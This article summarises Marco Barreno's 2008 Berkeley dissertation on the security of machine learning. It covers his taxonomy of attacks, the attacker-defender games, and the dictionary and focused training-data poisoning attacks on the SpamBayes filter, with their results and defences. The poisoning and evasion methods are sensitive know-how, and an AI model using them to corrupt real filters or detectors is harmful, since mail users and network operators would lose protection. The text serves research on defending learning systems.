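# Marco Barreno's 2008 Dissertation on the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms

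## What the dissertation is and which papers it was built from

*Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* is the doctoral dissertation of Marco Barreno, then a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. It is about what happens to programs that learn from data, such as spam filters and virus detectors, when somebody tries to make them fail. Barreno completed it in spring 2008, and the university issued it on 20 May as a 128-page technical report, UCB/EECS-2008-63. Barreno's advisor, J. D. Tygar, chaired the committee, and the other members were Anthony D. Joseph and John Chuang.

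Barreno's thesis is that the space of attacks on machine learning has "a structure that we can use to build secure learning systems". This contains two claims, and a reader could accept the first and doubt the second. The first is that attacks fall into an orderly arrangement, for which Barreno offers a classification along three axes and a model of attack and defence as a game. The second is that this arrangement helps in building secure learning systems. The support for it is more practical and consists of a survey of known attacks and defences, two working attacks on SpamBayes (a spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads at the time), and a trial of one method for detecting email viruses.

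The project grew out of a worry that each quality that made machine learning attractive also gave an attacker an opening. Because a learning program adapts to changing conditions, an attacker can influence it by changing those conditions. The program can pick out patterns that no one would think to write into a rule, but an attacker can blur those patterns or plant false ones. Even the statistically best rule makes some mistakes, and a patient attacker can search for them.

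### Classifiers, errors and stationarity

These programs are classifiers, functions that take an input, such as an email, and assign it to a class. Barreno uses only two classes, harmful and benign, and calls the harmful one "positive", as a doctor calls a test positive when it finds a disease. A learning algorithm selects the function from a large family of candidates, using a training set of correctly labeled examples. The selected function then classifies new inputs whose labels are not yet known.

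The commonest way of selecting is to look for the candidate that does best on the training set, with a handicap for complicated candidates. In Barreno's notation:

f* = argmin over f in Ω of [ Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f) ]

Ω is the family of candidates, and each training example is an input x with its true label y. The loss ℓ is a penalty for wrong answers, and the sum adds up the penalties for a candidate f over the training set. The term ρ(f) measures how complicated f is, and the number λ sets how heavily that counts. f* is the candidate for which the summed loss plus λρ(f) is lowest. The complexity term is meant to prevent overfitting, which means fitting the training examples so closely that the result is no use on other data. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) gives the extreme case of a lookup table that has the right answer for every training example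 but is no help with a new one.

A classifier makes a false positive when it labels a benign input "harmful", and a false negative when it labels a harmful input "benign". How much harm each error does depends on the application. In spam filtering, a false negative is a small annoyance because it only puts an advertisement in the inbox. A false positive can be worse, because people rarely open the spam folder and may never see the message. For an intrusion detection system, which watches a computer network for break-ins, false negatives are usually worse. A single one may let an intruder in, while a single false positive blocks one legitimate connection. However, if there are enough false positives, the administrators may switch the system off, which also helps an intruder. Barreno represents these differences with a cost function, which assigns a number to every combination of input, true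 label and assigned label. The true cost is often hard to compute, so the loss ℓ in the formula serves as a workable approximation.

Choosing a classifier by its performance on the training set makes sense only if later data come from the same probability distribution as the training data, an assumption called stationarity. It often fails in real data because habits and vocabulary change over time, and an attacker can make it fail on purpose.

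An imaginary filter looks at a single word, "invoice". Twenty of its training messages contain the word, 18 legitimate and 2 spam. The filter learns to deliver messages with "invoice" in them, and if future mail is like past mail, it will be wrong about one time in ten. Then a spammer puts the word into 50 new advertisements, and the unchanged filter delivers all 50 because the mail is no longer like the mail it was trained on.

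Suppose instead that the attacker wants the victim to miss real invoices. The attacker sends the 50 messages before the next round of training, and the victim correctly marks them as spam. Of the 70 training messages with the word "invoice", 52 are now spam, so the filter learns to block the word and the next real invoice goes into the spam folder. Checking the labels would not have helped, because they are all correct. The attack works because the training set is no longer a fair sample of future mail.

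Neither attacker had to break into anything, because a filter that retrains on incoming mail takes some of its training data from anyone who can send a message. This is why Barreno treats learning under a broken stationarity assumption as the central problem.

### The papers behind the chapters

The dissertation has five chapters, and the middle three contain nearly all the research. Each of these opens with a footnote in which Barreno names the earlier publications the chapter is based on.

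Chapter 2, on the classification and the game, draws on two papers: the 2006 paper, from a computer security symposium in Taipei that March, and "The Security of Machine Learning", which Berkeley issued in April 2008 as technical report UCB/EECS-2008-43. Chapter 3, on the attacks against SpamBayes, comes from "Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter", which Nelson, Barreno and colleagues presented at a San Francisco workshop in April 2008. Chapter 4, on email viruses, comes from "User Model Transfer for Email Virus Detection", a workshop paper from June 2006.

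| Part of the dissertation | Pages | Earlier publication | Its authors, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduction | 1–7 | none named | |
| 2. Framework | 8–39 | the 2006 paper | Barreno, Nelson, Sears, Joseph, Tygar |
| | | April 2008 technical report | Barreno, Nelson, Joseph, Tygar |
| 3. Attacks on SpamBayes | 40–61 | the spam-filter paper | Nelson, Barreno, Chi, Joseph, Rubinstein, Saini, Sutton, Tygar, Xia |
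| 4. Virus detection | 62–78 | June 2006 workshop paper | Barreno, Nelson, Sears, Joseph |
| 5. Conclusion | 79–86 | none named | |
| Notation and glossary | 87–103 | none named | |

The papers are less neatly divided among the chapters than the footnotes indicate. For instance, the survey in chapter 2 describes an attack on Polygraph, a system for detecting viruses that change their form, in almost the same words as the related-work section of the spam-filter paper. Barreno's footnote ties that paper only to chapter 3.

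Chapter 3 follows the spam-filter paper closely on how the attacks work, often sentence for sentence, but omits both of the paper's defences. One measures how much damage each message does to the filter before admitting it to the training set. The other adjusts the scores at which the filter calls a message spam or legitimate. Someone who reads only the dissertation could easily think the group had broken SpamBayes and never tried to repair it.

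Chapter 2 leaves out the main piece of mathematics in the 2006 paper, an analysis of a simple detector of abnormal data. The detector accepts any point inside a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its training points, then retrains on whatever it accepted. An attacker who keeps placing points at the edge of the sphere can move it, round by round, towards a target that it would once have rejected. In the simplest version, where the attacker supplies all the data, moving the sphere by D times its radius (with D greater than 1) takes at least e^(D−1) points, however many rounds the attack lasts. Barreno and colleagues cite Blaine Nelson's master's thesis for parts of this derivation. Nelson, one of the paper's five authors, had finished the thesis at Berkeley in December 2005. That may be why Barreno left the analysis out of his dissertation, though he gives no reason.

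Barreno chose four papers on one theme for the dissertation and left out other published work. One omission is a 2007 conference paper by Barreno, Alvaro Cárdenas and Tygar on the best way to combine several classifiers, which is listed in dblp, an online bibliography of computer science.

### Who did what

Barreno had nine coauthors across the four papers. Nelson and Joseph are on all four, Tygar is on three, and Russell Sears is on two. Barreno is listed first on three. The spam-filter paper lists Nelson first, Barreno second, and the rest alphabetically, which suggests that Nelson and Barreno led the work.

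Barreno thanks all nine in the acknowledgments. Sears is credited with helping to define the early stages of the research, and Benjamin Rubinstein with helping to advance the later ones. Barreno names Jack Chi, Udam Saini, Charles Sutton and Kai Xia as collaborators on the research that led to the dissertation. Barreno also thanks Joseph for close collaboration and for comments on the dissertation, and attributes all of the success at Berkeley to Tygar's mentorship and support. Barreno thanks Nelson for ideas and hard work, and calls Nelson "an instrumental partner in developing the concepts and results presented here".

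Acknowledgments are usually generous, but this one goes well beyond thanking a colleague for useful discussions, and it fits the record of authorship. Barreno does not say who contributed which chapters or ideas. He writes "we" throughout the main text, as is normal in computer science, and the "we" who developed the attacks on SpamBayes are plainly the nine people who wrote the spam-filter paper.

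Barreno shares credit for the inventions in the dissertation. The classification of attacks was first published under five names, the SpamBayes attacks are the work of nine people, and the virus detector is the work of four. We can safely credit Barreno himself with choosing these projects out of several, putting them in order, and arguing that they support a single thesis.

The notation table, the glossary and the closing chapter have no footnote naming an earlier publication, but that doesn't establish that their material is new. The notation table and glossary probably are new, since they exist to serve this dissertation. The closing chapter is less clear, because its review of the SpamBayes results reuses the wording of the spam-filter paper, and its open problems take up questions about secrecy that the 2006 paper had already raised.

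### The journal article

One of the four sources, the April 2008 technical report, was revised after the dissertation was finished. It has the same title and four authors as a later journal article, *The security of machine learning* (2010), by Barreno, Nelson, Joseph and Tygar. The journal, *Machine Learning*, received the manuscript on 8 April 2008, six weeks before the dissertation's date of 20 May 2008. It accepted a revised version on 15 April 2010, published the article online on 20 May 2010 and printed it that November.

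The article belonged to a special issue on machine learning in adversarial environments, which Pavel Laskov and Richard Lippmann guest-edited. In *CfP*, the call for papers, Laskov (2008) set a deadline of 31 March 2008 and promised final decisions by 22 August. The decision on this article came nearly twenty months late. The call also required authors who had already published related work to revise or extend it significantly. This applied to the Berkeley group, which had published its classification in 2006. In the article, the four authors describe the 2006 version as preliminary and say they have extended it to show how the classification shapes the game between attacker and defender.

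Chapter 2 contains a good deal of material that is not in the 2006 paper, including the formal game. But in a footnote, Barreno also traces the chapter to the April 2008 report, which came out a month before the dissertation under four names, so this material may already have been in the report. The chapter should therefore be compared with the report to judge what was new.

The 2010 article is a poor substitute for the report because the text may have been revised in the two years between them, and it differs from the dissertation's. The invented examples in chapter 2 concern an intrusion detection system, while those in the article concern a spam filter. The article has a paragraph, absent from the dissertation, on why the authors consider only two classes when SpamBayes uses three labels (spam, legitimate and unsure). It also presents the SpamBayes attacks, and a defence against some of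 them, alongside the classification. A passage in both texts must have existed by May 2008, but one found only in the article could date from any time between April 2008 and April 2010. Barreno may have cut it from the dissertation, or the four authors may have written it afterwards.

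## How it classifies attacks and defences

Barreno describes two goals for a classifier that guards a system. Integrity means keeping attackers away from whatever the system protects, and availability means keeping them from disrupting normal use. False negatives usually compromise integrity because they let something harmful in, while false positives usually compromise availability because they turn legitimate users away.

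Barreno's threat model, which describes what an attacker wants and can do, assumes a capable attacker. The attacker knows the learning algorithm and often knows something about the training set, such as its distribution. The attacker can usually send any input, and in some cases can add to the training data or change it. These abilities have practical limits. For example, the attacker cannot choose the labels if people label the training data by hand. In the 2010 article, Barreno and colleagues explain that they would rather overestimate the attacker's abilities than underestimate them.

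Barreno also generally assumes a zero-sum contest, in which the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. This simplifies the analysis, but as Barreno says, real gains and losses rarely match exactly. For example, a spammer may earn a fraction of a cent from a message that wastes ten seconds of somebody's time.

### Three axes and eight classes

The first axis is the attacker's influence. A causative attack uses some control over the training data to change what the classifier learns, while an exploratory attack exploits mistakes the trained classifier already makes, without affecting training. The second axis is whether the attack violates integrity or availability. The third is specificity, which is whether the attack concerns one input (targeted) or a broad class of inputs (indiscriminate).

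Barreno classifies attacks along three axes with two options each, which gives eight classes. He illustrates them with four hypothetical attacks on an intrusion detection system, each in two versions.

| Scenario | Targeted version | Indiscriminate version |
|---|---|---|
| Causative integrity: "The intrusion foretold" | Train the system to miss one particular virus | Train it to miss any one of several exploits that could carry the same payload |
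| Causative availability: "The rogue IDS" | Train it to block one protocol or destination | Train it to block much of the legitimate traffic |
| Exploratory integrity: "The shifty intruder" | Disguise one chosen intrusion | Modify many intrusions and use whichever gets past |
| Exploratory availability: "The mistaken identity" | Send intrusions that seem to come from one innocent machine, so that the system blocks it | Do the same to any convenient machine, or to many |

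In "The intrusion foretold", the attacker sends harmless traffic that resembles the virus while the system collects training data. The system learns to treat such traffic as normal, and the attacker sends the virus later.

In the imaginary example of the "invoice" filter, the spammer who put the word into 50 advertisements made an exploratory integrity attack. The attacker who sent 50 such messages before training, so that the victim would miss real invoices, made a causative availability attack.

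### The two games

Barreno then describes each attack as a game between a defender and an attacker. The exploratory game goes like this:

1. The defender chooses a learning procedure, H.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure, A_E, for producing the data that the classifier will face after training.
3. Chance supplies a training set X from a fixed distribution, and H turns it into a classifier, f = H(X).
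4. A_E produces a distribution, possibly making use of X and f, and chance draws an evaluation set E from it.
5. The defender pays the total cost, Σ C(x, f(x), y), summed over every input x in E with its true label y.

In the causative game, the attacker also chooses a procedure A_T at step 2 that determines the distribution of the training data. The rest of the game is the same, but the attacker influences both the classifier and the data it classifies.

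The first axis determines the attacker's available moves, specifically whether there is an A_T to choose. The other two axes determine the cost function C. It assigns high costs to false negatives in an integrity attack and to false positives in an availability attack. Only a few inputs have a high cost in a targeted attack, while many do in an indiscriminate one.

Suppose each advertisement that reaches the inbox does 1 unit of harm to the owner of the "invoice" filter, and each lost invoice does 20. The 50 disguised advertisements then do 50 units of harm. If the other attacker has trained the filter to block the word "invoice", and it blocks ten real invoices, the harm is 200 units.

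Barreno also allows for an iterated game, in which the players repeat these steps, see everything that happened in earlier rounds and try to minimise their accumulated costs. This suits attackers with long-term aims. Chapter 2 does not work out the best move for each side in any of these games. The games set out a problem, and anyone applying them to a particular system must still specify H, the attacker's options and C.

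### Where earlier attacks fall

Barreno sorts eleven earlier publications into the eight classes. Six fall under exploratory integrity, the largest group. Several of these describe getting spam past a filter by adding words typical of legitimate mail or replacing suspicious words with synonyms. In another, Tan, Killourhy and Maxion attacked stide, a detector that looks for unfamiliar sequences in the requests a program makes to the operating system. They rewrote two exploits so that the shortest unfamiliar sequence was longer than the stretch stide examines at one time.

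Four publications are about causative availability, including the group's own work on SpamBayes. Chung and Mok's "allergy attack" targets Autograph, a system that writes rules for blocking worms. The attacker's machine first scans the network so that Autograph classifies it as infected. The machine then sends packets that look like legitimate traffic to a chosen site, and Autograph writes a rule that blocks the site.

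Only two publications deal with causative integrity, and both also appear under causative availability. One is by Newsome, Karp and Song, whose "red herring" attack works on a learner that looks for features common to all malicious examples. During training, the attacker puts a useless feature into every malicious example, and the learner then treats the feature as essential. The attacker leaves it out of later malicious examples.

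The exploratory availability category has a single entry, a study of ordinary denial-of-service attacks, which work just as well on systems that don't use machine learning. Barreno says such attacks on learning components are not common. In the 2010 article, Barreno and colleagues suspect that an attacker who wants to deny service but has no control over training has better ways to do it.

Neither of Barreno's examples for this class fits the definition of an exploratory attack as one that exploits misclassifications. In "The mistaken identity", the detector correctly recognises the intrusions, and the harm comes from a policy of blocking the apparent sender. The other example is to send a spam filter so many images that it slows down, which would work even if the filter labelled every message correctly. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*,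 give a better example, junk data that sets off false alarms, though they confusingly call this a "red herring" attack too.

### The Kearns and Li bound

Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), the oldest work in Barreno's table, proves a limit on what any learner can withstand. The adversary has unlimited computing power and controls a fraction of the training examples. The learner succeeds if it very probably finds a rule with an error rate below ε, the tolerated error. No learner can guarantee this once the adversary's fraction reaches ε/(1+ε), no matter how much data or computing power the learner has. If ε is 0.1, the limit is about 9%.

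The proof constructs two possible sets of true labels that the learner can't tell apart. For example, there might be four emails, u, v, w and x. Email v is certainly spam and x is certainly legitimate. One of u and w is spam and the other is legitimate, but the learner can't determine which.

Suppose u is the spam, and honest examples of spam are v 90% of the time and u 10% of the time. The adversary controls one example in 11 and always uses it to present w as spam. Out of every 11 examples of spam, the learner sees on average v nine times, u once and w once. If w is the spam, the adversary presents u instead, and the learner sees the same mixture. The adversary does the same with the legitimate examples. The learner can only guess whether u or w is the spam, and a wrong guess means an error rate of 10%, which is not below the limit.

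This is a worst case over all possible distributions of data, so a particular spam filter could fail at 8% or still work at 10%. A given learner may fail at a much lower share, as SpamBayes did. Kearns and Li showed that a learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements with a large enough sample will very probably succeed if the adversary's share is below ε/4, or 2.5% in this example. Finding that rule may take impractically long.

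Learners can tolerate far more noise when it is random than when it is malicious. For some families of rules, they can cope with random label flips at rates approaching one half. Theorists are still studying malicious noise. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) compares it with a model in which the adversary also chooses which examples to corrupt.

### Defences against exploratory attacks

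Barreno's main suggestion against exploratory attacks is to limit what the attacker knows. The defender can try to hide the training data or which features the classifier uses. Barreno concedes that training data can rarely be completely secret, since it has to resemble real-world data that the attacker can also see.

An attacker can also learn about a classifier by probing it with test inputs and observing the results. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied how many probes this takes. Their attacker has one message that the filter blocks, one that it delivers, and an ideal sales pitch. The attacker tries to find the deliverable message closest to the ideal one, which takes much less work than reconstructing the whole filter.

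Lowd and Meek studied linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature and compare the total with a threshold. For yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is present, the attacker starts from the delivered message and reduces the number of changes that separate it from the ideal one. Each step undoes one change or replaces two changes with one, and the attacker keeps the result if the filter still delivers it. Lowd and Meek proved that this ends with at most twice the minimum number of changes, after a number of probes that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For continuous features, another method gets as close to the minimum as the attacker likes. Barreno reports that linear classifiers are vulnerable in this way under minor restrictions, but does not mention that both guarantees are approximate.

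Lowd and Meek also tried their method on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a list of 1,000 common words, attacks on naive Bayes filters needed a median of 34 word changes, about 10% more than the minimum, and 25,000 probes. These medians exclude failed runs, in which the attacker never found a word that made a difference. About one in six runs failed across the naive Bayes tests.

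Numbers like these make it plausible that limiting feedback would help, although Lowd and Meek say that an attacker who knows the domain can succeed with far fewer probes. Spam filters already limited feedback somewhat in 2008, for instance by not sending bounce messages. Barreno also suggests sending attackers false feedback, but gives no example of anyone doing it.

Randomisation is another untested suggestion. The classifier would estimate the probability that each input is harmful, then use that probability to choose a label at random. An attacker would learn less from each probe and could not exploit a blind spot forever. If the system raises an alarm on 5% of the intrusions in the blind spot, the chance of getting 50 of them through unnoticed is only about 8%. However, the classifier would make more mistakes on ordinary data. In their 2010 article, Barreno and his three co-authors left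 out the argument about blind spots and wrote that randomisation probably suits only a small number of situations.

Other researchers had already built defences, although Barreno gives no figures for how well they worked. Sculley, Wachman and Brodley used inexact matching to catch deliberately misspelled spam words. Globerson and Roweis designed a classifier that can cope when attackers delete its most useful features. Anagram, an intrusion detector by Wang, Parekh and Stolfo, checks randomly chosen pieces of each packet, so the attacker has to make every piece look normal. Dalvi and colleagues adjusted a classifier to allow for the changes an ideal attacker would make. Barreno points out that if the attacker changes nothing, the adjusted classifier gets some inputs wrong that the original got right.

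### Defences against causative attacks

When the attacker can reach the training data, Barreno turns first to robust statistics, the study of methods whose results a small amount of bad data cannot change much. If nine sensors report a temperature of 20 degrees and a tenth, which the attacker controls, reports 1,020, the mean is 120 but the median is still 20. Statisticians measure this resistance by the breakdown point, which is the share of the data an attacker must control to move the answer arbitrarily far. They also use the influence function, which measures how far contamination shifts the answer.

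Barreno's other proposal is meant for an attacker who controls all the training data. The defender runs several classifiers, called experts, and combines their predictions, giving more weight to those that have done well so far. The measure of success is regret, which is the combined classifier's total loss minus the total loss of the best expert in hindsight. If the best expert makes 40 mistakes in 1,000 rounds and the combination makes 70, the regret is 30, or 0.03 per round. In some versions of this problem, the defender can use methods whose regret per round shrinks towards zero, even against a hostile opponent.

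An attacker then has to fool all the experts, because fooling one achieves little. But low regret only means doing nearly as well as the best expert, so it doesn't protect the defender if they all fail together. The defender also has to learn the correct answers afterwards to know which experts to trust.

Both proposals are based on mathematics that others had established, and Wagner had already recommended robust averages for sensor networks. Chapter 2 has no experiments on either proposal, so their value for secure learning was still a conjecture. In the 2010 article, the authors call their work on defences "more tentative" than the rest, even after adding RONI, a method for filtering training data.

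### What changed after 2006, and the missing bound

The three axes had the same names in the 2006 paper, but two of the definitions were different. In that paper, Barreno and colleagues defined an exploratory attack as one that tries to discover information about the learner, through probing or offline analysis. An availability attack was one that caused so many false positives and false negatives that the system became useless. By 2008, "exploratory" covered any exploitation of the classifier's mistakes, even if the attacker had discovered nothing and a disguise worked by luck. Availability attacks were now mainly those that caused false positives, which made them easier to distinguish from integrity attacks.

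The 2006 paper contains neither the games nor the table of earlier attacks. Its defences, described there as speculative, include some that chapter 2 omits, such as testing a retrained system on known intrusions to detect tampering. The paper proposes randomisation partly as a defence against targeted causative attacks, whereas in the dissertation Barreno discusses it only as a defence against probing.

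The most substantial omission is the bound on how many attack points it takes to shift the simple outlier detector, the sphere that retrains on whatever it accepts. The minimum of e^(D−1) points to move it by D times its radius applies when the attacker supplies all the data. If the detector starts with N legitimate points, the minimum is N(e^D − 1). For N = 1,000, that is about 19,000 attack points when D = 3 and about 147,000 when D = 5.

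The number of points the attacker needs grows exponentially with distance because the detector keeps every point it accepts, and each one makes the average harder to move. A new point shifts an average of 1,000 points by about a thousandth of the radius, but an average of 10,000 by only about a ten-thousandth. The attacker also needs more points when there are fewer rounds of retraining. If there are no legitimate points to begin with, moving the sphere three radii takes at least 27 points over four rounds, but the minimum falls towards about 7 as the number of rounds increases.

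This was the group's only formula for how much work an attack in one of the eight classes (causative, targeted, integrity) would take. By leaving it out, the dissertation lost an example of how to measure security but little reassurance, because Kloft and Laskov showed that the exponential growth depends on the detector's unlimited memory. If the detector keeps only a fixed number of points, the attacker's work grows only linearly. With a memory of 1,000 points and a simple rule for discarding old data, moving the detector five radii takes about 5,000 points instead of 147,000. They also found that further restrictions, such as a cap on the attacker's share of the traffic, can make the attack arbitrarily difficult again. Nelson accepts in his own dissertation, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), that a detector with unlimited memory adapts poorly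 to legitimate changes.

### How well the axes hold up

Barreno says that the three axes are independent, which is true in the sense that one can describe an attack for every combination. But some axes separate real attacks better than others. Of the eleven publications in the table, none is listed as both causative and exploratory and only two are under both integrity and availability, but eight are under both targeted and indiscriminate. Most techniques can apparently be used either way, depending on what the attacker wants. Barreno does call each axis a spectrum, especially the one from targeted to indiscriminate.

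Kloft and Laskov used only the first two axes when they applied the scheme, and they limited it to two-class problems. Barreno has the same limit, which is inconvenient for a filter like SpamBayes that can also mark messages "unsure". A legitimate message marked "unsure" is not quite a false positive, but the recipient may still miss it. The defences in chapter 2 depend almost entirely on the first axis, even though Barreno promises in the introduction to discuss each area of the attack space.

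The taxonomy has no separate class for attacks on privacy. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues noted that someone who knows a classifier's decision boundary might be able to infer confidential facts about its training data. This would have counted as exploratory under the old definition, since the attacker is discovering information. It doesn't fit naturally under the 2008 definitions, because the attacker may cause no errors and interrupt no service. Barreno discusses leaked information elsewhere as an open question, mainly because it might help with other attacks.

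The axes also leave out how much an attacker can change. Nelson kept all three axes in 2010 but wrote that "the most important aspect of the adversary is how he can alter data". A spammer can write anything, but only in a limited number of messages. An attacker who sends extra traffic through a network may be able to alter every measurement a detector makes, but each one only slightly. Nelson treats these as separate models of attack, although both attackers are causative and could have the same goal.

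## What its spam-filter and email-virus experiments found

In chapter 3, Barreno tries out one part of the classification on a real spam filter, SpamBayes. He describes two causative availability attacks, an indiscriminate one called the dictionary attack and a targeted one called the focused attack. In both, the victim is an organisation that regularly retrains the filter on the mail it receives. The attacker can write anything in the body of an email but has little control over the header, and the victim always trains on the attack emails as spam.

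### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes breaks each email into tokens, which are mostly words, plus items such as pieces of web addresses and header lines. It gives every token w a score between 0 (typical of legitimate email, or ham) and 1 (typical of spam):

P(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / [N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w)]

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and ham emails in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of those emails that contain the token w. SpamBayes then pulls the score towards 0.5 so that a token it has seen only once or twice doesn't have too much influence. With the default settings, which Nelson gives, this has the same effect as adding one imaginary email with a score of 0.5 to the average.

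Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham emails, and a word appears in 5 of the spam and 50 of the ham. Its score is 5/55, or about 0.09. If the victim then trains on 101 attack emails that contain the word, it appears in 106 of 5,101 spam emails, and its score rises to about 0.68. Smoothing changes these scores only slightly, to 0.10 and 0.67.

The attack changes the spam scores of rarer words more. The smoothed score of a colleague's name that appears in ten ham emails and no spam rises from 0.05 to 0.90, while the score of a word that already appears in 3,000 spam and 4,000 ham emails stays at about 0.43. The attack therefore does the most damage to the unusual words that used to mark a message as legitimate.

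To score a whole message, SpamBayes takes at most 150 of its tokens, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them with a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for pooling independent tests:

I = (1 + S − H) / 2, where S = 1 − χ²₂ₙ(−2 Σ log q(w))

Here q(w) is a token's smoothed score, n is the number of tokens used, and χ²₂ₙ is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. S is the chance that n random numbers between 0 and 1 would have a product as small as that of the token scores, so it is close to 0 for a message full of ham-like words. H is the same calculation with 1 − q(w) in place of q(w). (S and H follow Nelson's notation; Barreno swaps them.) By default, SpamBayes labels a message ham if I is at most 0.15, spam if I is above 0.9, and unsure otherwise.

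If an email's only significant tokens are three words like the first one above, the attack raises its score from 0.02 to 0.77 and changes its label from ham to unsure. If they are three names like the colleague's, the score after the attack is 0.98 and the email goes into the spam folder. Barreno regards ham marked "unsure" as nearly as bad as ham marked "spam", because the user has to search through the doubtful messages either way.

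### One attack with different knowledge

In the dictionary attack, the attacker sends emails that contain an entire dictionary. After training on them, the filter treats ordinary words as a sign of spam. The attacker aims to make the filter so unreliable that the victim turns it off and then sees all the spam.

The focused attack is meant to stop one particular email. Barreno's example is a contractor who wants a customer to miss a competitor's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing the names of the competitor, its products and its employees. The bid contains many of the same words, so the filter may reject it.

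Barreno argues that these are the same attack with different amounts of knowledge. The attacker's beliefs about the next legitimate email x form a probability distribution p, and the attacker chooses an attack email a to make the expected score of x as high as possible:

max over a of E_{x∼p} [I_a(x)]

I_a is the message score after the victim has trained on the attack email a. Adding a word to the attack email doesn't change the score of any other word, and according to Barreno, raising a word's score never lowers a message's score. Adding words therefore never weakens the attack. An attacker who knows nothing about the next email should include every possible word, and a dictionary is a practical approximation. An attacker who knows the email's exact words needs only those, since other words make no difference.

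The second step isn't quite right. Nelson notes that a message's score can fall when a token's score rises, because SpamBayes uses only some of the tokens. Suppose a message has two words that each score 0.99 and a third that scores 0.5, which the filter ignores. The message scores 0.999. If the third word's score rises to 0.61, the filter starts to count it, and the message's score drops to 0.991. This hardly matters to an attacker in practice, but it means the argument explains why the attacks should work well without strictly proving that they are optimal. Barreno also leaves open the more realistic problem of finding the best attack email of limited length.

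### How well the attacks worked

The experiments use the TREC 2005 spam corpus, which contains 92,189 emails. Its legitimate mail comes from the energy company Enron, whose emails became public after investigators subpoenaed them. For the dictionary attack, Barreno randomly sampled an inbox of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and divided it into ten parts. He trained the filter on nine parts plus the attack emails and tested it on the tenth, repeating the process until each part had been the test set once.

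After training on data that included 101 attack emails, about 1% of the total, the filter misclassified 36% of ham (legitimate email). The attack emails contained the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. Emails using a standard English dictionary of 98,568 words did less damage because the dictionary lacked slang and common misspellings. A simulated attack with every possible token soon made the filter reject all ham.

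In the 2010 article, Barreno and colleagues report the two kinds of error separately, using smaller inboxes of about 1,000 messages, again with 1% contamination. With the Usenet list, the filter sent 24% of ham to the spam folder and marked another 29% as unsure. With the English dictionary, the figures were 12% and 23%.

The attacker's job is harder than the 1% figure suggests, because that figure is a share of messages and the attack messages are very long. Barreno reports that at 2% contamination, the Usenet attack emails contain 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail. That is about 86% of the tokens in the combined training set, and it makes each attack email over 300 times as long as the average original message, which has fewer than 300 tokens.

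An administrator could easily notice such emails, but Barreno assumes that nobody inspects the training data. He argues that few users could tell which spam would harm a filter, and that attackers could adjust their emails to get past simple size checks. He doesn't test any such adjustment in the chapter. Nelson later found that 25,000 Usenet words were also enough to make the filter unusable at 1% contamination, though an email that long is still nearly 90 times the average length.

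In the focused attack, guessing 30% of a target email's tokens was enough to change its label 60% of the time. This main result comes from the spam-filter paper, in which Nelson and colleagues attacked 20 target emails using a 5,000-message inbox. Barreno repeats it in the chapter's summary, but the body of the chapter describes a newer experiment with a 10,000-message inbox and ten runs for each of 20 targets. In that experiment, an attacker who knew half the tokens changed the label every time, and 75% of the targets went to spam.

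Both the dissertation and the earlier paper by Nelson and colleagues give 300 attack emails as 16% of the original training set, but 300 is 6% of 5,000 messages and 3% of 10,000. The error is therefore older than the dissertation, and it is unclear which number is wrong. In the dissertation, 100 attack emails against a 5,000-message inbox also change the label nearly 100% of the time, while Nelson and colleagues give 32% for the same conditions. Barreno probably carried over that inbox size from the paper.

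In the 2010 article, Barreno and colleagues ran 35 focused attacks with 1% contamination, or about ten attack emails in an inbox of 1,000. When the attacker guessed 30% of a target email's tokens, the attack changed the label of 70% of the targets, mostly to "unsure". Guessing 90% changed every target's label, with 79% of the targets labeled spam.

Barreno expects similar attacks to work on BogoFilter and on the learning component of SpamAssassin, which use nearly the same algorithm, but did not test either. SpamAssassin combines its learner with other checks, so the attacks may have little overall effect on it.

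### The omitted defences and the reaction

One of the two defences that Barreno left out adjusts the filter's thresholds, and it had mixed results when Nelson and colleagues tested it. The defender trains a filter on half of the data, scores the other half, and picks the thresholds that best separate spam from ham. This could work because a dictionary attack raises the scores of both, so spam may still score higher than ham. The defence stopped the filter from labelling any ham as spam, but it also made the filter unsure about almost all spam, even at 1% contamination.

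The other defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), worked much better. Before accepting an email for training, the defender trains small filters with and without it and compares their accuracy on messages with known labels. If the email makes the filters significantly worse, the defender leaves it out. In a first trial, RONI rejected every dictionary-attack email and none of 120 ordinary spam messages.

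Barreno and colleagues tested RONI more thoroughly in 2010. It again removed every dictionary email, but also rejected about 3% of ordinary mail. Without any attack, this lowered the filter's accuracy on ham from 97% to 95% and raised its accuracy on spam from 80% to 87%. Training with RONI took about a hundred times as long, although the researchers had not tried to make it efficient.

RONI removed only 7% of focused-attack emails when the attacker had guessed 10% of the target's tokens, and 25% when the attacker knew them all. Even in the second case, the filter classified 79% of the targets as spam or unsure. RONI measures an email's effect on messages the defender already has, so it can miss a focused attack, which is meant to harm a message that hasn't arrived yet.

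People working on spam filters had already discussed this kind of attack. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes a 2004 technical report by Henry Stern, Justin Mason and Michael Shepherd, who added common English words to the spam that a filter trained on. In two tests, the share of flagged messages that were actually spam fell from 84% to 67% and from 94% to 84%. Barreno calls both SpamBayes attacks novel and doesn't cite this report. The dictionary attack is a more extreme version of the same idea, so the main new contributions are its scale and the measurement of how few messages it takes.

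Graham-Cumming concluded that such poisoning was real but "either impractical or defeatable". He had tried a different attack and needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 spam emails past a filter. The Berkeley group ruined a filter with about a hundred messages, which is good evidence that poisoning can be practical, at least if nobody notices how large the messages are. RONI's success suggests he was right that the dictionary attack could be defeated, but the focused attack remained unsolved.

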